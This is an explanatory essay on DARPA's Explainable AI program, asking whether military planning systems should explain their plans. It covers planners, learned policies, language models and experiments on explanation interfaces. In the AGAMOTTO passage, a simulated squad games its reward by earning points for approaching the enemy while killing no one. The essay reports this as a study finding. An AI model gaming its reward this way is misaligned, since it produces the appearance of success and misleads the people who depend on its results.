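# DARPA's Explainable AI program and the demand that military planning systems explain their plans

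## What would it mean for a military planning system to explain a plan?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) trace the field back more than four decades, to expert systems that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its premise was that warfighters must understand their AI partners to trust and manage them.

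Planning is a difficult case for that premise. When software labels a photograph, a person can often check the label by looking. A planning system proposes a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, to reach a stated goal. People find out only later whether the plan was good, and the reasons for it may depend on facts that nobody reviewing it has in mind. Whether it makes sense to demand explanations depends on whether an explanation can give the real reasons for a plan, whether the demand makes plans worse, and whether explanations help people accept good plans and reject bad ones.

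### What a staff does, and where software comes in

Commanders of larger units plan with a staff of officers. In the US Army, the staff follows the military decision-making process, a seven-step method for turning a higher headquarters' orders into an order that subordinate units can execute. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes planning in four parts. Mission analysis establishes the objectives, constraints and available resources. The staff then develops several courses of action, the military term for candidate plans put before a commander. It analyzes them through wargames, simulations and risk assessments, then submits them to the commander for a decision.

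Before the wargame, each candidate course of action has to pass a screening. Sri Lanka Navy doctrine lists five tests, which are much the same elsewhere. A course of action must be suitable (it would accomplish the mission), feasible (the force has the time and means), acceptable (the likely losses are worth it), distinguishable and complete. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* explains the last two as meaning that the candidates must differ from each other and that each must address all the tasks. In the wargame, the staff plays every surviving candidate against selected enemy courses of action to find its weaknesses and work out what the force would do if events went differently. So officers already routinely explain plans to one another. A staff officer who briefs a candidate has to show that it can succeed and how it compares with the others.

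Software can do clerical work in this process or devise the plan itself, and what it has to explain depends on which it does. Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in which their brigade used AI tools mostly for clerical work. The tools pulled tasks and deadlines out of the division's order and produced structured drafts for mission analysis. When the plans officer talked through his concept for twenty minutes in front of a map, one tool turned the transcript into a draft order within half an hour. The officers developed courses of action by hand. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that an experiment at the US Army's staff college also confined AI agents to mission analysis, comparing a two-student team that used the agents with a conventional staff of fourteen.

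When software does clerical work for a planning staff, its output needs checking more than explaining. The Fort Polk tools produced wrong unit designations, invented names for control measures and got travel times wrong by thirty to sixty minutes. According to the officers, the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the tools' output as validated. The staff also knew the reasons for the plan, since its own officers had made it. When software proposes the course of action, the staff no longer has that knowledge.

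### A convoy and a bridge

Suppose a supply convoy has to reach a depot by one of two roads. The commander believes the northern road takes 4 hours and the southern road takes 7. She doesn't know that the bridge on the northern road cannot carry loaded trucks, but the planning system has this fact in its data. Engineers could strengthen the bridge in 6 hours, which would bring the northern route to 10 hours in all. The system proposes the southern road.

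The commander and the system have both reasoned correctly, but from different facts. The system proposes south because its facts make south better by three hours. The proposal looks like a blunder to the commander because north is better by three hours on her facts.

### Three kinds of planning system

What the software could tell her depends on what it holds inside. A **symbolic planner** searches over actions whose conditions, effects and costs somebody has written down explicitly. For the convoy, the written model might be as small as this:

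| Action | Condition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive north | Bridge can carry loaded trucks | Convoy at depot | 4 hours |
| Strengthen bridge | Engineers available | Bridge can carry loaded trucks | 6 hours |
| Drive south | None | Convoy at depot | 7 hours |

The planner searches for sequences in which every action's condition holds when that action begins and the last action leaves the convoy at the depot. It finds two: driving south, which takes 7 hours, and strengthening the bridge and then driving north, which takes 6 + 4 = 10. It returns the faster one. The bridge's weakness is an explicit entry in the model, so a program can retrieve and show it to the commander.

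Real planners of this kind are larger and messier. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that expands a high-level tactical concept into a detailed plan by interleaving planning with scheduling, routing and estimates of enemy action, attrition and consumption. The reason for one line of such a plan may depend on several of those calculations. The written model may also leave out much of the war. *Command and Control Training Centers* (Domshlak, Even-Zur and colleagues) describes SHOGUN, a system that controls simulated forces in training exercises. It uses a classical, deterministic planner, which treats every action as having a single certain outcome, although the exercises involve uncertainty, partial information and an opponent. Any reasons it could offer would come from that simplified model. Čyras and colleagues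 say that being symbolic hardly makes modern reasoning systems explainable, though they suspect that such systems are more immediately intelligible than machine learning.

A **learned policy** is a rule for choosing actions that a neural network has acquired by training, usually through reinforcement learning. The standard formulation has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each step. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts it to maximize the expected value of

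$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

the sum of all future rewards $r$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy trained on many simulated convoys, some of which got stuck at weak bridges, might turn south at the junction every time. But there would be no entry in it for the bridge, only the network's numerical weights.

A prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute shows how different those weights can be from any reason a commander would accept. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) trained a simulated squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad in a digital copy of a training village at Fort Irwin, California. The agents received only the coordinates of their own position and of the objective's expected position. The reward table gave 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, deducted 5 for losing the friendly one, and added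 or deducted about half a point for each individual death. It also added 0.002 points for every decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy and deducted 0.0008 for every decision that took it farther away.

After nearly four hours of training, the average reward had levelled off at 7.75 per episode, and the squad was killing nobody. Corbett attributes this to early convergence on paths that were only locally optimal. The points seem to have come from moving closer, the only item in the reward table that gives points without a kill. A variant without the bonus for exploring unfamiliar states still averaged 8.20, again with no kills. Moving closer added more points than moving away subtracted, so even pacing back and forth would have produced a small net gain. Of the five variants, only the one in which Corbett had switched off the rewards for individual deaths recorded any kills, and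 its average reward was just 2.04. None of the five met his standard for success.

AGAMOTTO is at an early stage, and Corbett proposes to start future training from the leader's own plan. But if a commander asked why the squad moved as it did, the accurate answer would probably be that the movement raised the expected score. That would give her no reason to think the attack would work.

A **language model** is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and it can write a course of action as prose. Like a learned policy, it holds its knowledge in weights, and it has no table of actions and costs unless somebody puts one in the prompt or connects it to a tool that has one. Unlike a policy that only steers convoys, it can also write out reasons. The text it writes as its reasoning, before or with its answer, is its stated reasoning, or chain of thought. For the convoy, this might be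 a clear paragraph about load limits. The same model could have written an equally clear paragraph in favor of the northern road, so the paragraph alone does not establish what produced the choice.

The Fort Polk officers thought the most dangerous failure was polished output in the correct style that was factually wrong, with nothing to mark the error. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, studied a system called Donovan and found its computational and geospatial reasoning insufficient. Choosing between two roads requires both kinds of reasoning. Their finding may not hold for newer tools. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, note that the US Army has experimented with such models in planning events for several years, but that the models' effect on human thinking and decisions remains unexplored.

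Park and colleagues rate rule-based systems as highly interpretable and criticize systems that learn directly from raw data for lacking interpretability, a serious defect where officers must justify decisions by doctrine. Their evidence for this criticism is thin, because the learned systems they review in that category handle matters such as drone communications and underwater modems, not plans. Their own design combines all the approaches, so an explanation would also have to identify which component determined the choice.

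### Three things a commander might be asking for

Someone who asks a planning system to explain a plan may want any of three things, and a good answer to one may be useless for another.

An officer may want to know *why the plan should work*. The answer is that the southern road is open, the trucks have fuel for seven hours, and the depot can wait that long. These reasons address the staff's own tests of suitability and feasibility, and she can check them without knowing anything about the software. They would hold even if the system had picked the southern road at random.

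Or she may want to know *why the plan beats an alternative*. An answer to "why this plan and not that one?" is called a contrastive explanation. Here it would be that the northern bridge cannot carry loaded trucks, so going north would take 10 hours, not 4. What counts as an answer depends on the alternative she has in mind. Telling her that the southern road takes 7 hours wouldn't answer her question, because she already knows that and it's why she prefers north.

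The remaining request is to explain *how the system arrived at the plan*: which facts it used, which options it examined and what it was trying to minimize. An engineer investigating a failed mission needs this most. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, regard a trace of the reasoning steps as the simplest form of explanation, but point out that its value depends on who receives it, just as a physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague. The first expert systems offered only traces of the rules they had applied. Čyras and colleagues recount that critics found these traces left out the system's general goals and its problem-solving strategy.

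Čyras and colleagues classify explanations a little differently. They group "why not?" with "what if?" questions. For example, if the engineers needed only two hours, north would take 6 hours and be chosen. They also include explanations that show a user how to modify the system so that the same information yields a better result, though these were still rare in the work they surveyed. Methods for generating all these explanations differ between kinds of planner.

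With the small symbolic planner, the commander can see why south is better by comparing 7 hours with 10, and the planner used the same comparison to choose it. With AGAMOTTO, an officer could write a sensible tactical rationale for one of the squad's movements, but it would have no connection with the score that drove them.

### Terms for judging an explanation

An *interpretable model* is one whose workings a person can follow without a separate explanation. The three-row table above is an example, because anyone who can add can reproduce the planner's choice. Whether a model is interpretable depends on its size and the reader as well as the type of software, and a table of fifty thousand actions probably would not be.

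A *post-hoc explanation* comes after the decision, from something other than the process that made it. For example, a second program might observe a learned policy sending convoys south and report that the policy avoids weak bridges.

An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the reasons that determined the output, not merely plausible ones. That second program's report is faithful if the bridge's weakness caused the policy to choose the southern route, and unfaithful if the policy chose it only because most of its training convoys had gone south. Anyone can test the symbolic planner's explanation by editing the bridge's entry so that it can carry loaded trucks, which makes the planner switch to the northern route.

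A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. Suppose engineers strengthened the northern bridge yesterday and nobody updated the system's data. If the system explains its route as "South, because the northern bridge cannot carry loaded trucks," it gives a faithful account of a bad plan. The explanation is still useful because a commander who has heard from the engineers can see at once what to correct.

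*Appropriate trust* means relying on a system only when it is right. The commander shows it if she accepts the southern route while the bridge is weak and overrules the same proposal once she knows the bridge has been repaired. This differs from greater confidence in the system, which would make her less likely to overrule it when she should.

Because she makes the final decision, *plan quality* (how good the system's plan is) can differ from *team performance* (how good the outcome is once people have accepted, changed or rejected that plan). If she overrules the system while the bridge is still weak, the trucks drive north, stop at the river and wait six hours for the engineers. The team takes ten hours instead of the seven that the system's plan would have taken.

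## Why did DARPA hold that warfighters must understand their AI partners?

Researchers wrote software to explain the behavior of simulated pilots and soldiers long before DARPA's program began. In its August 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA cited this work and argued that machine learning had since overtaken the kind of AI that such explanations suited. It also gave its reasons for believing that users needed explanations.

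### Explanation before machine learning

According to DARPA, early AI systems reasoned by logical inference over symbols that people could more or less read, so developers could build explanations from traces of that reasoning. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) recount in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* that the developers of MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system, added explanations because doctors would not accept its diagnoses without them.

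But the traces left out the reasons behind the rules. They also held too much programming detail, as Johnson (1994) argued in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*. His alternative system, Debrief, worked with a simulated fighter pilot. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, partly funded the research.

After a simulated mission, a user could pick an event, such as the pilot's decision to start using its weapons, and ask for the reason. Debrief restored a copy of the situation in which the pilot software had made the decision, then ran the software again with facts removed one at a time. Write $d(s)$ for the action the software chooses in situation $s$. A fact $f$ counts as a reason for that action if

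$$d(s \setminus \{f\}) \neq d(s),$$

meaning that the software would have chosen differently without it. The decision to use weapons took seven reruns to explain. Two established that the other aircraft mattered, and five found which facts about it did, among them that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also listed what the pilot might have done in slightly different circumstances, which was to fly toward the aircraft and close the distance.

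This method is aimed at faithfulness because it looks for the facts that changed the output. Johnson notes, however, that Debrief could miss a reason if it was the absence of something. Removing facts one at a time would also miss two facts if either alone was enough to produce the output. Johnson reports that trials with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behavior and building confidence in it. He gives no figures, and users can gain confidence in a system without trusting it appropriately.

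Van Lent and colleagues worked on Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which an Army captain commands about 120 simulated soldiers. The player writes the plan himself, as a table of tasks for each platoon in each phase, and the software determines how the soldiers carry it out. During the review after the mission, he can click on a soldier and ask questions. The developers called this feature "Explainable AI" twelve years before DARPA's solicitation.

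The menu offered five questions, covering the platoon's mission, progress, organization, casualties and ammunition. Trainees could not ask why the platoon acted as it did. The software contained an instruction to secure a building's perimeter before assaulting it, but not the purpose of doing so. The developers had also built explanations of what individual squads were doing, but removed them, partly because they revealed behavior that broke Army doctrine. So even hand-written software could lack the reasons a user wanted, and its owners could find an accurate explanation inconvenient.

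As a remedy, van Lent and colleagues proposed writing down the domain's first principles and having an automated planner derive the soldiers' behavior from them. The same process would produce both the behavior and its explanation, so the two would be sure to match.

DARPA changed the field's direction because it thought hand-written systems had failed. They cost too much to build and handled real-world complexity badly. David Gunning, who managed the program, told an interviewer for AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* that people "could never quite specify knowledge in the right way." The methods that succeeded, including reinforcement learning and deep neural networks, build their own internal representations from data. A printout of every multiplication a network performs would explain nothing to a pilot.

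That reasoning is sound for traces. It's weaker for Debrief, which didn't depend on a full trace, because anyone can also rerun a neural network with altered inputs. But Debrief could work with individual facts that a pilot would recognize, which a network usually lacks. The simulated pilot's memory had an entry recording that the other aircraft was hostile, and Debrief could delete it. A network that takes in raw sensor readings has only numbers, and deleting one seldom removes a recognizable fact.

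### What the claim says

DARPA held that explainable AI "will be essential if users are to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI partners. DARPA's program page replaced "users" with "future warfighters," and the U.S. Department of Defense repeated this wording almost exactly in *XAI* (2022), a project summary it published after the program ended. The change is significant because neither of the two users described in the solicitation is in combat. One is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate further, and the other is a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system on later missions.

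According to this claim, an explanation helps the user understand the system, understanding lets her trust it appropriately, and appropriate trust lets her manage it well by choosing what to delegate and when to intervene. Any of these steps can fail. The commander of the convoy might read that the northern bridge cannot carry loaded trucks and conclude that it is closed to all traffic. She might understand the explanation but, because it was so clear, accept the system's next proposal without checking it. Or she might judge the system correctly but have no time left to change the order.

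"Essential" goes further than the chain, because it implies that no substitute, such as a long record of tests, would do. DARPA's own list of users' questions makes this doubtful. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed six questions that a user might ask an AI system. Two are about why the system made a particular decision and why it rejected the alternatives. The other four are about the system in general: where it does well, where it goes wrong, when to rely on it and how to correct its mistakes.

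A warfighter can learn why the system made a decision only from an account of that decision. But she could learn much about where the system goes wrong from a good test report, even one that gives none of the system's reasons.

DARPA planned to measure how explanations affected users. In his briefing, Gunning proposed that users rate the clarity and usefulness of explanations, and that evaluators test whether users could predict what the system would do, did their own tasks better, and trusted the system appropriately afterwards. DARPA counted the ability to correct the system's mistakes as "extra credit" because it thought this was beyond most machine learning of the time. In the solicitation, DARPA also acknowledged that explanations might make users perform worse.

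The evaluation plan did not test whether explanations were essential. The evaluator would compare the new systems with existing machine-learning techniques with a basic interface. Testing necessity would have required another group of users who received no explanations but spent the same time practicing with the system or studying its record. Without that group, a good result would show that explanations help, but not that users needed them.

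### How DARPA designed the program

DARPA set problems in two areas. In data analysis, a system would learn to classify events in a mix of video, images and other data, and an analyst would use its explanations to weed out false alarms. In autonomy, a system would use reinforcement learning to learn a policy for a simulated vehicle or other agent, and a test operator would use explanations of its behavior to decide which future tasks to give it. DARPA reasoned that operators would need these explanations because real missions often depart from the conditions a system was designed for.

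The solicitation suggested three strategies. *Deep explanation* meant changing how neural networks learn so that they acquire features people can name, or training a second network to write explanations of the first. *Interpretable models* meant learning something readable from the start, such as a list of rules or a model of causes, even if it performed somewhat worse. *Model induction* meant treating any system as a black box, varying its inputs, and inferring an approximate model, called a surrogate, that people can follow. Model induction descends from Debrief's reruns, but Debrief experimented on the pilot software itself to explain one decision, while a surrogate is a separate model that may not match the original.

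For the convoy, deep explanation might yield a network with an identifiable internal feature for weak bridges. An interpretable model might be a short list of rules, one of which sends loaded trucks south when the bridge's limit is too low. With model induction, researchers might run the opaque policy on thousands of imaginary road networks and find that it nearly always avoids weak bridges. DARPA wanted all three approaches because it assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable and hoped to give later developers a range of compromises between accuracy and explainability.

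DARPA had chosen eleven development teams by November 2017, when Gunning (2017) presented a program update, again titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The briefing for bidders had estimated $800,000 to $2 million a year for each team. A separate group at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a research institute in Florida, was to summarize psychological theories of explanation and build a computational model to predict which explanations would work. IHMC also drew DARPA's chain as a diagram, from the explanation to the user's mental model (her picture of how the system works), and then to performance, appropriate trust and appropriate use. The diagram paired the stages with tests of satisfaction, comprehension and performance.

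The Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. The teams would choose their own problems and measures for the first 18 months, then spend the next 30 on common problems set by the laboratory. This kept the developers from evaluating their own work in the later phase, though the laboratory is itself part of the US Navy.

### How much of the program concerned planning

Six of the eleven teams worked on the autonomy problem, and three of those six also worked on data analysis. The learned policies in this area count as planning systems, and DARPA preferred explanations of high-level decisions to explanations of low-level motor control. DARPA gave planning in the narrower sense one sentence, which said that explanations "may cover" the other planning and control modules an autonomous system would probably include. None of the eleven teams listed a planner as the model it set out to explain.

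Gunning's operator also gets an explanation later than a commander would need it. The operator sends an unmanned vehicle on a long mission and wants a debrief when it returns, to learn why it succeeded, failed or turned around. By then the operator knows how the mission went. A commander reviewing a course of action has to judge it before anyone has moved, and a mistaken judgment can get people killed. Evidence that explanations help in a debrief would therefore be encouraging for military planning, but it wouldn't show that they help commanders judge plans in advance.

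### Do users need reasons, or only reliability?

The philosophical case for DARPA's position starts from the fact that war keeps producing situations in which nobody has tested the equipment. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) accept that people can trust most equipment on its reliability alone, but argue that truly autonomous weapons will not be predictable enough for this in the changing conditions of war. Warfighters would need the deeper trust that people place in one another, which depends on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions.

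Slides from a talk on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, develop the comparison. A soldier's trust in her equipment is "thin" because she needs to know only what it will do in familiar conditions. Her trust in a comrade has to be "thick." Training cannot include every situation the two will meet, and she can predict what he'll do in a new one only if she knows why he acts. Roff and Danks were concerned with machines that make plans reaching beyond an immediate goal, whether or not the machines also learn.

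Gunning gave an example of how a good record can mislead. Researchers trained a network to tell huskies from wolves, and it did well. When they checked which parts of each picture it was using, they found that it relied on snow, which appeared in all the wolf photographs and none of the husky photographs. Tests on similar photographs would never have exposed this, but anyone who knew that the network relied on snow could predict that it would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

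The argument, then, is that a record of reliability supports trust only in conditions like those of the tests, that war brings other conditions, and that people who know a system's reasons can predict how it will behave in them. The argument depends most on the last step, which has the least support. That step holds only if the explanation is faithful and includes whatever will matter in the new situation. Roff and Danks doubt that human ideas of reasons and beliefs fit such machines, particularly ones that learn. The remedies on their slides are a specialist handler for each system, training together with the whole unit, and a new way of developing and buying weapons. Roff and Danks share DARPA's view of the problem more than its solution, since none of these remedies is an explanation interface.

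Service members may not base their trust on explanations. According to Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, their trust in working with AI depends on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they believe it to be, and how it is regulated. This does not show whether they should trust it.

The philosopher Nathan Wood takes the opposing view in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He argues that combatants can use a weapon responsibly without being able to explain its behavior, as long as they can reliably predict when it will work and when it won't. Armed forces have used some autonomous weapons on this basis for decades, including missiles that home in on radar stations. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it worked.

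Wood also answers the argument from new situations. He takes an example from Holland Michel's 2020 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, in which a drone maps an unknown network of tunnels. No one can predict exactly what the drone will do, because no one knows what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and even of a computer program with one fixed output for every input. He argues that users need to be able to predict what a system will do *given* what it meets. His reply counters the claim that autonomy as such makes a system unpredictable, but it is a weaker answer to the husky example, where users believed they could make such predictions and were wrong about the cases their tests had left out.

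Wood's practical objections are stronger. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody can read an explanation during the mission, and a list made beforehand of everything that might influence the weapon would be either too long to use or incomplete. A human supervisor may have only moments to read an explanation. One short enough to read in that time will omit many of the factors behind the decision, and a full one may overwhelm her. Wood also worries that commanders will assume anyone can operate a system that explains itself, and will neglect the long practice with one particular machine that he thinks matters most. He compares this practice to how handlers work with military animals. He thinks explanations mainly serve the engineers who design systems and find their faults. The Swedish defense research agency FOI reached a similar judgment about the techniques then available,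 in a report quoted in a catalogue by the Inclusive Design Research Centre. The agency called for more research on whether these techniques help users.

Much of Wood's case depends on the speed of combat, and it is weaker when a staff has hours or days to examine a plan. Reliability is also harder to establish for plans than for weapons or drugs. An army can fire a missile at test targets repeatedly, and a trial can give a drug to thousands of patients. But a division carries out its plan for a particular river crossing only once, and nobody learns how the rejected plan would have gone. A simulation can run a plan thousands of times, but it tests the plan only against the assumptions its designers built in. For routine daily convoys, a record of performance might provide most of what DARPA wanted from explanations, so "essential" seems too strong there. It is more plausible for large operations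 that no one will repeat.

A staff can also check a plan by wargaming it, without knowing the system's reasons. This is probably the best alternative to explanation that planners have. But a wargame depends on what the staff already know. If no officer has heard that the northern bridge is weak, the northern road will come out three hours faster in the wargame and the staff will reject the better plan. If the system's explanation mentioned the bridge, they could send an engineer to inspect it.

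## What did the DARPA program build and find?

The eleven development teams worked from May 2017 until the program ended in 2021. Much of what they built explained how a system had recognized something in a picture, video or text. The six teams that worked on the autonomy problem did work closer to planning, because they had to explain choices between actions.

### What the teams built

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) described the teams' methods after the first year. Raytheon BBN Technologies, a defense contractor, matched individual artificial neurons with concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so its system could report that it had recognized a bicycle by those parts. Texas A&M University built surrogate models of deep networks. Rutgers University's method picked out the few training examples that best represented a model's inference. Carnegie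 Mellon University looked for the training data that had most influenced a policy's choices.

Charles River Analytics, a research company, looked for the places where a network represented concepts that users would recognize, then added and removed those concepts to see how the output changed. It used the results to build a causal model. The idea was much like the one behind Debrief, the 1990s software that explained a simulated pilot's decisions.

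The team's 2021 paper, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues), reports that many reinforcement-learning agents that seem to perform well are extremely brittle and don't lend themselves to explanation. This is a problem for DARPA's premise because, as with AGAMOTTO's simulated squad, a faithful account of such an agent's choice may contain nothing that a user would accept as a reason. The team also found that causal models allow rich explanations, but that presenting them to people isn't always straightforward.

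### Reward bars and saliency maps

Oregon State University published the most detailed experiments on explaining an agent's decisions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that controlled a tank in the middle of a small map with four quadrants. Each turn, it had to attack an object in one quadrant. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. It had learned to estimate the future score of each possible attack, but it didn't predict what would happen next in the game.

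The team explained the agent's choices in two ways. *Reward decomposition* splits the estimated score into parts that people can name. Normally an agent learns a single number $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward it expects from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Here it learned a separate number for each type of reward $c$, such as damage to an enemy fort or damage to a friendly one, and chose the action with the highest sum:

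$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a).$$

The interface drew each part as a bar. Suppose a learned policy for the convoy worked this way and might score the southern road at −7 for time and 0 for stuck trucks, and the northern road at −4 for time and −20 for stuck trucks. From the totals, −7 and −24, the commander would learn only that the policy favors the southern road. The bars would show her that the northern road gains 3 points on time but loses 20 on stuck trucks, which is a contrastive explanation. This explanation is limited but faithful, since the policy adds up the same numbers to make its choice.

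The bars wouldn't tell her why the trucks would get stuck, though. For that the team used *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the output. The software changed one object $u$ at a time, for instance by removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30 percent. It then measured how far each reward estimate moved:

$$\Delta_u = \left| Q_c(s'_u, a) - Q_c(s, a) \right|,$$

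where $s'_u$ is the situation with that one change. The bigger the difference, the brighter the object appeared on the map. In the convoy's case, changing the bridge's load limit should move the estimate for stuck trucks a lot, so the bridge would light up.

The experiment's 124 participants had no training in AI, and most had played strategy games. Anderson and colleagues divided them into four groups, which saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. All participants went through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

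Participants who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, did better than those who didn't see them (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps did not reach the usual standard of significance (p = 0.086).

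The reward bars also helped a few people find a flaw in the agent. During training it had sometimes attacked at random, even hitting friends, and its estimates still included penalties for such attacks after it had stopped making them. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia." All eight participants who noticed it had seen the reward bars. This is an encouraging sign that a faithful explanation can expose a fault, but eight is a small share of the 124 participants.

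The results for prediction were worse. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. On three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations were the least accurate and those with no explanation were the most accurate. One participant with no explanation correctly predicted an attack, reasoning that the target had the lowest health of any enemy. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's health, then who was friend or enemy, and got the same decision wrong.

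*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that every group did worse than random guessing when the agent's choice went against intuition. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, against 10 times for the other three groups combined. Using bars and maps together slowed each decision by more than the sum of their separate delays.

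These results are only limited evidence against explaining plans. Participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation of that decision, so they had to generalize from the explanations of earlier ones. That is a fair test for DARPA's test operator, but a commander reviewing a course of action has an easier task because she can read the explanation of that plan. The experiment does weaken the link between explanation and prediction in DARPA's argument, since people who could give a better general account of the agent still could not reliably predict what it would do.

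### Using the search itself as the explanation

The team suspected that the agent was part of the problem, so they built one that plans ahead. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) speculate that people may struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no coherent picture of its own world.

The new agent played Tug of War, a game built with the StarCraft II engine. Two players spend money on buildings that produce troops, and the troops march along two lanes to attack the other side's bases. Every 30 seconds, each player decides what to buy. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agent makes that decision. One neural network ranks the possible purchases, and a second predicts the next state of the game from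 both players' purchases. The agent has also learned to estimate its chance of winning from any state.

The agent considers its 20 most promising purchases and the opponent's 10 most promising replies to each. From every resulting state it considers 5 more purchases of its own and 3 replies. That makes 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 possible situations one minute ahead. It assumes that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for it, and so it looks for the first purchase $a_1$ that achieves

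$$\max_{a_1} \min_{b_1} \max_{a_2} \min_{b_2} V(s_2),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are its own purchases, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the opponent's, and $V(s_2)$ is the estimated chance of winning from the situation they lead to.

This agent falls between the symbolic planner and the learned policy. It searches over explicit actions and states, which people can read, but it learned the effects of those actions instead of getting them from a programmer. The tree of possibilities it searches is a faithful explanation of its choice, because the agent uses that tree to choose. But the tree doesn't show why the network predicted a particular state.

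A tree with 3,000 endpoints is too big to read in full, so Lam and colleagues wanted to know whether people could find faults by checking single steps. Five of the system's own developers and designers spent about four hours reviewing 13 games the agent had lost, concentrating on moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped sharply.

They found several significant errors. In one, the agent predicted that a badly damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow. In another, purchases in the top lane changed the predicted number of troops in the bottom lane, although the lanes don't affect each other. The agent also predicted that the opponent would have a type of troop it had no building to produce. The developers concluded that the agent needed more training in such situations.

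The test was small, and its conditions were very favorable because the people searching had built the system and knew which games had gone badly. Dodge and colleagues also report a comparison between two groups of eleven students with no expertise in AI. One group saw the search tree, and the other saw explanations of an agent that didn't look ahead. The students with the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, against 20 in the other group, and reported 9 flaws against 4. Still, a tree gives people more to talk about, and the number of statements is little indication of whether they were right.

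For military planning, the larger worry is that people can catch only errors that contradict what they already know this way. The developers recognized impossible predictions because the game has fixed rules, which they knew perfectly. An officer could likewise spot the error in a plan that had trucks covering 300 kilometers in an hour. But the commander who doesn't know about the weak bridge would find nothing odd in a tree where loaded trucks cross it. Much of what matters in an operation, such as how an enemy battalion will react to an attack, has no fixed rules to check it against.

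### A review procedure borrowed from the Army

From watching people use these explanations, the Oregon State researchers concluded that participants had to invent a method for studying the agent as well as understand it. The researchers adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for reviewing training. In the original form, soldiers compare what was supposed to happen with what did happen, discuss why, and record what they learned.

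In the version for AI, the user first predicts what the agent will do. After watching the decision, she writes down what the agent did, why it seems to have done it, and what she would change. She then checks the explanation for faults. Dodge and colleagues hoped that asking for a prediction first would get people to question the agent instead of going along with it, but they did not test that step separately.

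Khanna, Dodge and colleagues ran the experiment in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). Its 65 participants had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They all saw the same search tree, cut down to five of the agent's twenty candidate purchases, and looked for faults in two decisions. The researchers chose ten faults based on errors the agent had made, then exaggerated those that were too small to notice easily. Half the participants followed the review procedure, while the others searched however they liked.

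| | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The procedure nearly tripled the share of faults people found, even though it adds nothing to the explanation itself. A larger share of their reports were also correct, so the gain didn't come simply from reporting more.

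Even with the procedure, though, people missed more than three quarters of the faults, and more than four fifths of their reports were false alarms. The researchers had told everyone that the agent would lose, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. A staff officer reviewing a plan from a system that is usually right would probably look less carefully. Because everyone saw the tree, the experiment measured the value of the procedure but didn't measure how many faults people would have found with no explanation.

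The approach may suit a planning staff better than most other users, because a staff wargame is already structured like a search tree. Officers could compare the system's predictions with their own, turn by turn, before anyone moves.

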